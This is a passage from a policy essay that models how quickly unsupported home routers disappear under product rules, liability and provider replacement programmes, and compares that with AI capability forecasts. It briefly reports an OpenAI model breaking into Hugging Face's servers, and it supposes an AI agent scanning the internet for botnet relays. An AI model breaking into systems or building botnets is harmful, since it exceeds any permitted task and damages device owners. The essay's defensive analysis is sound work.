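*Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) uses essentially the same replacement rate to plan spare parts for particle accelerators. It warns that the rate holds only once failures and replacements are in balance, because a machine full of new parts needs few spares in its first years. Households bought their routers at different times, so balance is a fair assumption for a whole country, but not for a provider that has just sent every customer a new model.

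In a short period *du* about *u* years ago, owners bought (*N*/*m*) *du* devices, and a fraction *S*(*u*) of them is still running. Adding up the survivors of every age gives the whole base, *N*, because the area under the survival curve equals the mean life. When the rule has been in force for *t* years, the unhardened devices are those more than *t* years old. Adding up only those, and dividing by *N*, gives the unhardened share:

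*R*(*t*) = (1/*m*) × ∫ *S*(*u*) *du*, from *u* = *t* to infinity

This assumes that every device sold after the rule starts is hardened and stays that way, and that no older device gets a fix.

### Fixed lives and constant retirement

If every device lasts exactly *m* years, as in the town, the formula becomes

*R*(*t*) = 1 − *t*/*m*, until it reaches zero after *m* years

If owners instead retire devices at a constant rate whatever their age, *S*(*u*) is e^(−*u*/*m*) and

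*R*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/*m*)

If devices last seven years on average, constant retirement removes about 13 percent of the remaining old devices each year. *When do firms sell high durability products?* (2025), a paper about light bulbs, treats fixed lives and constant retirement as special cases of the Weibull distribution, a family of lifetime curves. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for fixed lives and the second is for constant retirement.

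| Mean life | Unhardened after five years | Time to halve | Time to fall by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0% or 37% | 2.5 or 3.5 years | 4.5 or 11.5 years |
| 7 years | 29% or 49% | 3.5 or 4.9 years | 6.3 or 16.1 years |
| 10 years | 50% or 61% | 5.0 or 6.9 years | 9.0 or 23.0 years |

Most products probably fall somewhere in between, with few early failures and more as they age. *Unused power surge compromises U.S. road vehicles sustainability* (2026) models the retirement of American road vehicles with a Weibull curve that has a shape value of 3.6, where 1 would mean a constant retirement rate. If routers followed a curve of the same shape and had a mean life of seven years, 32 percent would be unhardened after five years. The unhardened share would halve in 3.5 years and fall by 90 percent in 7.4 years.

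*Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (2025) traces such calculations back to actuaries and to Alfred Lotka, and finds that the choice of lifetime curve hardly affects the overall dynamics of industrial replacement. That roughly holds here for the time to halve the vulnerable population, which varies by less than a year and a half when the mean life is seven years, but not for the time to cut it by 90 percent, which varies by almost ten years.

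A three-year delay before new rules take effect, roughly what the EU gave manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act, adds three years to every time in the table, because shops keep selling unhardened devices until the rules apply. With a mean device life of seven years, halving the vulnerable population then takes 6.5 to 7.9 years from the law's adoption, and cutting it by 90 percent takes 9.3 to 19.1 years. Across the whole range of mean lives, halving takes 5.5 to 9.9 years.

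Legislators have more control over the delay than over how long people keep their routers. Cutting the delay from three years to one would bring the halfway point forward by two years, while persuading people to replace their routers after an average of five years instead of seven would bring it forward by only 1.0 to 1.4 years.

### Phones, computers and cars

*The Lifetime of Android API vulnerabilities* (Thomas, Beresford and colleagues, 2015) tested a curve of this kind on phones, using Google's monthly figures to measure how quickly they moved to each new version of Android. It modelled the share of phones still on older versions as 100 percent during an initial delay, followed by the same kind of exponential decline that a constant retirement rate produces. The delay averaged 81 days. Half of phones had the new version, or a later one, after 347 days, and 95 percent did after 1,230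 days.

They then forecast that 95 percent of phones would have the fix for one serious flaw by about the end of 2017, five years after the fix was released. In *The lifetime of an Android API vulnerability*, Carter, Thomas and Beresford found that the share had passed 95 percent in May 2017, seven months earlier than forecast but within the forecast's standard deviation of 1.23 years.

The decline slowed as the unprotected share got smaller. The share fell from 29.4 percent in April 2015 to 5 percent in May 2017, a decline of about 57 percent a year. Over the next two years it fell to 1.8 percent, a decline of about 40 percent a year. These rates are far too fast for routers, because phones get software updates and owners replace them often. But the decline is likely to slow near the end for routers too, because the owners who act early leave the count first.

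The Conficker worm, which infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, provides a longer record. Defenders soon took over the internet addresses that infected computers contacted for instructions. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used these contact attempts to track the infection in 62 countries. After the peak, the number of infected machines in each country fell by a fairly steady percentage each year, ranging from about 23 to over 50 percent, with a median of 37 percent. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

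In many countries, infected machines disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista, the main systems that Conficker infected. Asghari and colleagues conclude that people with infected computers were less likely than the average consumer to upgrade. If owners of vulnerable routers are similar, the routers that botnets use stay in service longer than the average router, and the ten-year row of the table may describe them better than the seven-year row.

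Cars show how slowly a rule for new products can spread, even when governments enforce it well. The United States has required electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, on new light vehicles since September 2011. In 2023, 80 percent of registered vehicles had it as standard or optional equipment, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). The institute forecasts that the share will reach 95 percent in 2034, 23 years after the rule, although makers had been fitting the system since 1995.

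A rule can still save time. In an earlier forecast, the Highway Loss Data Institute (2015) estimated that requiring certain crash-avoidance features on 2016 models would bring the 95 percent mark forward by up to six years. Without the requirement, some features were decades away from that mark.

### Retiring old devices early

A faster decline requires owners to retire old devices before they otherwise would. Under constant retirement, an extra retirement rate *r* changes the formula to

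*R*(*t*) = e^(−(1/*m* + *r*)*t*)

Halving the unhardened share in two years requires the two rates to add up to 0.347 a year. If the mean life is seven years, ordinary replacement contributes 0.143, so the extra rate must be about 0.20. This means removing about 18 percent of the remaining old devices each year beyond ordinary replacement. The figure would be 14 percent with a mean life of five years and 22 percent with ten.

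If there are ten million old routers and five million are retired in the first two years, such a programme would have to account for 2.9 million of those retirements, since the other 2.1 million would have happened anyway. Every replacement would also have to be hardened. If the programme starts during the three-year delay, many owners will replace an old router with a new one that also predates the rule, though the new one would have some support left.

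Conficker's median decline was faster than this programme requires, but Microsoft could send a removal tool to Windows computers through automatic updates. There is no equivalent for a router whose maker has stopped issuing updates. Several countries also ran campaigns against Conficker, in which national centres helped internet providers warn customers with infected computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. Some providers may not have passed the warnings on because no one controlled the worm any more.

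Warnings seem to work better on people who ask for them. *Am I Infected?* (2025) reports on a Japanese service that lets people check their home network for risky devices. Users who learned that a device was past the end of support often dealt with the problem, but few of those with an open Telnet login did. The unsupported models included 14 NEC routers that went on sale between 2010 and 2016. People who choose to check their network are more careful than most, so these results probably wouldn't hold across a whole country.

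The benefit of replacing a device early depends on how long it would otherwise have stayed in use. Franco, Bennani Smires and colleagues make the same point about programmes that replace inefficient household appliances. If all routers last exactly seven years, a router picked at random has 3.5 years left on average, but a six-year-old router has at most one. A discount for the oldest routers would then mostly pay for purchases that were about to happen. If routers are instead retired at a constant rate regardless of age, each has seven years left on average, so replacing the oldest ones brings the same benefit as replacing any others.

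### Why the share can stop falling

The formula counts a device as hardened for as long as it stays in use. If a rule requires only five years of support, this overstates how many devices are hardened, because the first devices sold under the rule start to lose support after five years.

In the long run, the share of devices past support is the share more than five years old, *R*(5). With a mean life of seven years, this is the 29 to 49 percent already given for the European rules. With a mean life of ten years, it would be 50 to 61 percent, as in the table.

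The share of devices that either predate the rule or are past support therefore falls for five years and then stays level. With a mean life of seven years, it never falls by 90 percent. To keep only a tenth of devices past support, makers would have to support each device for 6.3 years if all routers lasted equally long, or for 16.1 years if the same fraction of the remaining routers were retired each year. If the five years of support began at a model's launch and the average customer bought it two years later, 57 to 65 percent of devices would be past support.

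An unsupported device made under the rule should still be safer than an unsupported one from 2015, because it was more secure when it left the factory. This advantage shrinks the longer the device stays in use.

### Shares and absolute numbers

A botnet operator needs a certain number of devices, but rules are usually judged by the share of devices that comply. If the installed base grows, the unhardened share falls faster than the number of unhardened devices. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026), which also counts the survivors of each year's purchases, separates growth from replacement for this reason. With a mean life of seven years and a constant retirement rate, 49 percent of routers would still be unhardened after five years if the number in use stayed the same, and 38 percent if it grew by 5 percent a year. The number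 of unhardened routers would be the same in both cases.

The next table shows how long it would take for the number of end-of-life devices to fall from the 2.17 million in the 2021 scans to 60,000, about the peak size of Raptor Train, and to 1,500, about the size of the KV botnet's JDY cluster. It assumes that sales of insecure devices stop and that the mean life of a device is seven years.

| Lifetime pattern | Until 60,000 remain | Until 1,500 remain |
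|---|---|---|
| All last exactly seven years | 6.8 years | 7.0 years |
| Curve shaped like that for American vehicles | 9 years | 12 years |
| Constant retirement | 25 years | 51 years |

If those patterns hold, the first two rows are probably too high, because they are based on an ordinary mix of ages and these devices were already old. The times to reach 1,500 differ by more than forty years even though all three rows use the same mean life. The long tail therefore comes almost entirely from an assumption about how owners treat very old devices, so the 51-year figure is not a forecast.

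A thirty-year-old router is probably more likely to be thrown out this year than a new one, because power supplies fail and old equipment stops working with newer networks. A constant retirement rate assumes the two are equally likely to go. *Cellular IoT Traffic Characterization and Evolution* (2019) reports that about 30 percent of the connected devices it studied could use only 2G mobile networks. When an operator switches off 2G, those devices go offline together, whatever their age. Replacing copper telephone lines with fibre has the same effect on routers built for copper.

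The tail could also be longer than 51 years. Suppose four fifths of the old devices have an average of five years left, and the other fifth, forgotten in cupboards and on warehouse walls, have an average of fifteen, so the overall average is still seven. The number of devices would halve in a little over four years, slightly sooner than with a single rate, but would take 85 years to fall to 1,500. That figure isn't meant literally either, but it shows how much the end of the curve depends on a minority of owners whom surveys and scans have barely studied.

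### Checking the model against the scans

The number of unsupported devices in Wang and colleagues' scans stayed level, but that doesn't rule out that devices were being retired at a constant rate, which would have removed only about 7 percent of them in the last six months.

Assuming a fixed lifetime fits less well. If every device lasted exactly seven years, and the ages of these devices were spread evenly between three and seven years, an eighth of them would have disappeared over the same period, unless continued sales made up the difference.

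The time since support ended provides a second test. About 23 percent of the devices with a known end-of-life date had been unsupported for more than five years. If the same number of devices lost support each year and sales stopped when support ended, a constant retirement rate with a mean life of seven years would predict 49 percent, the vehicle curve 15 percent, and fixed lives about 8 percent. Under those assumptions, the real pattern would lie between the vehicle curve and constant retirement.

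This test is rough, because the number of devices losing support probably varied over time. One very common D-Link camera in Wang and colleagues' data had lost support only two years earlier. A few such models could lower the 23 percent figure regardless of how long devices last.

*Cellular IoT Traffic Characterization and Evolution* provides another rough check. In August 2018, the devices it studied averaged more than 8.5 years old, counted from the year each model came out. If owners bought them three years after release, which is only a guess, their real average age was about 5.5 years. In a stable installed base, the average age is half the mean life if all devices last equally long, and equal to the mean life if the same fraction of devices is retired each year. This gives a mean life of 5.5 to 11 years, close to the range used here. However, the average age was still rising, so the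 base was not stable, and equipment such as electricity meters may last longer than home routers.

### Data that would narrow the range

The best data would be yearly router sales and at least one reliable count of routers in use. *E-waste Statistics Guidelines on classification, reporting and indicators*, from the Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development, calls this the most precise way to estimate a product's lifetime curve, and suggests household surveys as an alternative. Its standard categories are too broad to help much with home routers, because it groups them with mice, keyboards and external drives. It also counts broken appliances that people still own, so including unplugged routers kept in drawers would overstate how long routers stay in use. UNITAR-SCYCLE's *E-waste Statistics Guidelines (Third Edition)* has since updated many of the technical parameters.

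With better records, we could use the Highway Loss Data Institute's method. The Institute uses thirty years of vehicle registrations to calculate what fraction of cars disappears at each age, without assuming a particular curve. It also found that cars are leaving the road more slowly with each model year, and that new registrations fell by 22 percent in 2020. Either change would make a model like ours less accurate, because it assumes steady sales and a fixed lifetime curve.

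In a stable installed base, the unhardened share after five years equals the share of devices that are more than five years old today. A survey could therefore estimate *R*(5) by asking people only whether their router is more than five years old, and checking the model number if they don't know. Internet providers could produce better estimates because they know when they supplied each router and when it last connected. They could use these records to calculate how many routers survive to each age, including the very old ones that determine the tail.

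## How device turnover compares with AI forecasts

If devices last seven years on average, a product rule adopted today would halve the number of vulnerable ones by 2033 or 2034. Some well-known forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Others expect AI to match human experts only around 2050, by which time almost every router now in use will be out of use.

AI agents can already break into other people's computers, as the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's servers did. But Buterin's liability proposal concerns an AI that could cause a catastrophe. Forecasts of when AI will automate its own research or outperform human experts are the closest available guide to when that might be possible, though none of them is about routers.

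### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development that year. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

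The forecasts varied by method. Extending the recent improvement in AI models' research judgment gave July or September 2027, while extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. A fuller model, using only simulations that matched recent progress, gave February 2027.

The biggest reason for the new forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current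 acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published benchmark data show a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic, but only 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. The forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 therefore depends heavily on one company's recent progress and on evidence that few people have seen.

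Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, goes further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also quotes Anthropic's statement, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. It is hard to tell which way this statement is biased, because a company selling shares benefits from appearing to progress quickly but also has a legal reason to disclose risks early.

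OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company has an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but may miss it.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

The AI Futures Project publishes grades of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70 to 90 percent. The scenario was too fast, but most other forecasts were too slow by a wider margin.

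Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest behind. AI researchers did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a survey from December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

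Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now. People have underestimated what AI can do much more than how quickly it changes the economy.

The forecasts are also unstable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's central date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if keeping it meant dismissing all its software engineers. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. New evidence could move these dates later just as quickly.

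METR's measurements are steadier. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model would complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

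METR's older set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described a model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year and already thought that too low. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, among other things, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

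### Forecasters who expect slower change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They give no date for a superhuman researcher. Two of them made the original argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They were also announcing a new research organisation built on this view, so they have a stake in it.

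Their argument about delays doesn't fit hacking well, because it is easy to check whether a router has let an intruder in, and criminals need nobody's approval to adopt a new tool. But replacing millions of routers is the kind of slow organisational change they describe. If they are right, delays may hold back defenders more than attackers. They also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, which is a reason to start hardening devices whatever the timeline.

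The most distant of the dated forecasts comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10 percent of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a human. Lee contrasts this with investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. Of Benaich's ten predictions for the previous year, two came true, five partly did and three failed.

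| Forecaster | Event | Central date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on method |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that automates all white-collar work | Around the end of 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Altman, OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company goal, with no range |
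| Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| LEAP panel, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 | – |

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are for different events, which explains part of the gap between them. An AI could automate research inside one company long before AI could do most office work at a competitive price. LEAP ran its survey before METR's report on Anthropic, and Todd's comparison suggests that such panels tend to predict dates that are too late. A date well before 2050 therefore seems more likely, but there is little evidence for 2027 in particular.

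### What AI already does with firmware

AI has already made it easier to find flaws in cheap devices. *TP-Link Tapo C200*, a blog post from December 2025, describes a security researcher's weekend project on a camera that costs less than €20. The researcher, who was not familiar with the camera's type of processor, used AI models to explain the decompiled code and found several flaws in the latest firmware. The flaws affected about 25,000 cameras that were directly exposed to the internet.

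These flaws could crash the camera or disconnect it from its network. The researcher did not try to find out whether they would also let an attacker take it over, so they may be of little use to a botnet. TP-Link took far longer to respond than the researcher took to find the flaws. The researcher reported them on July 22, 2025, and published after 150 days, when TP-Link had missed its own target of late November. TP-Link issued a security advisory a day later. It still supported the camera, so a patch was at least possible.

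CERT Polska's discovery of the MikroTik flaws shows that AI can also help find ways to take over a router. The same tools work on firmware that its maker no longer fixes, where published flaws will not be patched. AI could therefore reveal flaws in many unsupported devices that have no known ones today, and this does not depend on the devices getting older.

Attackers are also using AI more. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. But good practice includes installing updates, which unsupported routers no longer receive.

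AI companies can refuse to help hackers who use their models, but they cannot control a model that anyone can download. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If old routers last seven years on average, ordinary replacement removes only about 8 percent of them in seven months. Keeping a new hacking ability inside closed models therefore delays its spread by much less time than the old devices take to disappear.

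### Why AI defences miss unsupported devices

Defenders can use the same AI tools to find flaws and often to draft repairs, which could shorten the years that makers take to update old components. They could also check a maker's other products for the same flaw, which might have caught the five affected models that Netgear never mentioned in 2017.

Many devices accept only firmware with the maker's digital signature, so they won't install a patch written by an outsider. The maker has to test, sign and publish the update, and it has no obligation to do so for a retired model. If it has shut down its update server, even a signed patch would reach only owners who went looking for it. AI might make late patches cheap enough that more makers would choose to offer them.

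AI could also help volunteers adapt replacement firmware to more models, but owners would still have to install it.

Formal verification uses a computer-checkable proof to show that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Makers could use verified components in new firmware, which would make a product rule more valuable, but a router built in 2019 still runs the old code.

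Automated inventories are the most useful of these tools for old equipment. An internet provider could use AI to match the routers in its records with makers' scattered end-of-support dates, and then decide which to replace first. That would save work and let a replacement programme start sooner. But the records would often omit cameras connected to the router, and somebody would still have to send out every new router and plug it in.

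Defenders could in theory use AI to break into old devices and fix the vulnerabilities themselves. The FBI did something similar with court approval after the KV botnet takedown, but restarting a device undid the changes. In most countries, it would be a crime for anyone else to try this, and one faulty change could cut thousands of homes off from the internet.

### Turnover beside the forecasts

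The next table compares three measures that governments could adopt in December 2026. It shows how long each would take to reduce the number of vulnerable devices, and what share would be left under a short, a middle and a long AI timeline.

The short timeline ends in December 2027, as in the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. The long one ends at the start of 2050, LEAP's median year. The middle one uses an assumed end date of December 2031, five years from now. That date is within the range Halstead considered plausible in August, and the five years match Buterin's premise.

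The calculation uses a mean life of seven years, and each range covers both fixed lives and constant retirement.

| Measure | Years to halve | Years to fall by 90% | Left in December 2027 | Left in December 2031 | Left in January 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule, three years' notice | 6.5–7.9 | 9.3–19.1 | 100% | 71–75% | 0–6% |
| Owner liability, one owner in five acts at once | 2.6–3.3 | 6.1–14.6 | 69% | 23–39% | 0–3% |
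| Provider-led replacement | 2.4–2.5 | 5.7–9.7 | 76% | 17–27% | 0–1% |

The provider row covers all home routers. Its figures are based on the assumption that providers supply 70 percent of them and replace these fast enough to halve their number in two years, while the other 30 percent disappear only through ordinary replacement. The last part of the reduction takes so long because of that 30 percent.

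The rows for liability and provider-led replacement show best cases, in which every replacement made from the first day on is secure. If shops kept selling insecure devices for another three years, liability would take 5.6 to 6.3 years to halve the number in use. A legislature would also need time to pass a liability law, and providers would need time to order equipment.

Few of the inputs are direct measurements. The 70 percent figure comes from a household survey in one country. The three years' notice is about what the EU gave makers under the Cyber Resilience Act. The seven-year life is inferred from surveys and Wi-Fi data, and nobody has established which retirement pattern is right. The response to liability and the speed of the provider programme are assumptions, and they matter most in the first few years.

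The liability result is especially sensitive to how owners respond. Halving the number of vulnerable devices by the end of 2027 would require about 42 percent of owners to act at once, and a 90 percent reduction would require about 88 percent. Because the expected penalty may be only cents a year, even one in five owners acting seems optimistic.

### Would the incentives come too late?

On the short timeline, all three measures leave at least two thirds of the vulnerable devices in place, and a product rule would not have started. On the middle timeline, a provider programme would have removed roughly three quarters or more of them. But if ten million devices are vulnerable today, at least 1.7 million would remain, nearly thirty times the peak size of the Raptor Train botnet.

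Having fewer vulnerable devices would barely slow an operator who needs only a few relays. If ten million such devices were spread at random among the roughly 3.7 billion usable addresses of IPv4, the older internet addressing system, a program that contacts 1,000 addresses a second would find 100 of the devices in about 37 seconds. It would need about six minutes if 90 percent of the devices disappeared, and about an hour if 99 percent did. An AI agent that wanted relays like those of the KV cluster could easily wait that long.

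Finding 60,000 devices for a large botnet at the same speed would take about six hours today, and more than three weeks if 99 percent of such devices were gone. Operators can search faster than this, especially if hijacked devices join the search, as Mirai's did. But each device removed weakens a flooding attack, so partial reductions help much more against floods than against hidden break-ins.

A small programme would achieve more by removing the most abused models first. In Wang and colleagues' scans, one D-Link router accounted for 43 percent of the devices known to have been unsupported for more than five years. A provider that had supplied a single model like this could replace it in months, well within even the short timeline.

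Attackers would then look for another model. The JDY cluster recovered to its old size in two and a half years by adding devices from six other makers. AI-assisted discovery of flaws could shorten that delay. Tay and colleagues found hundreds of models open to old public attacks, so attackers have many to choose from. Targeting would work best if providers kept updating their list as attackers switched models, since a one-time campaign might gain only a few months.

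Hardening can still be useful after powerful AI arrives. If such an AI arrives at the end of 2027 and the yearly chance of a catastrophe stays the same for the next decade, the risk depends on the average number of vulnerable devices over those ten years. If each measure retires a constant fraction of devices each year, that average would be 68 percent of today's number under the product rule, 37 percent under liability and 28 percent under provider-led replacement. If the danger were instead greatest in the first year, the measures would prevent very little.

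Governments might also slow AI development. The AI Futures Project's forecasts exclude this possibility, although the forecasters want it to happen. A delay of about a year and a half beyond 2027 would give the provider programme time to halve the number of vulnerable devices. The product rule would need about six years to do the same.

If LEAP's 2050 forecast is right, almost every device now in use would have time to wear out, and a product rule would be the simplest measure because it needs no campaign to replace devices. The table is based on the assumption that devices made under the rule stay secure for as long as people use them, but five years of support would not ensure that. Longer support periods matter most on this timeline, because lawmakers would have time to require them and the extra years would protect several generations of devices.

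For the short timeline, the only promising measures are those that leave the old device in place, such as remote updates and filters that block outside logins. Such filters probably ended most Mirai infections in Telefónica Colombia's network, though they would not stop a botnet like Kimwolf. They could put a large share of exposed devices out of attackers' reach before the end of 2027, which none of the measures in the table can do. An incentive meant to work that soon would have to apply to internet providers, since they can make these changes without waiting for millions of owners to act.
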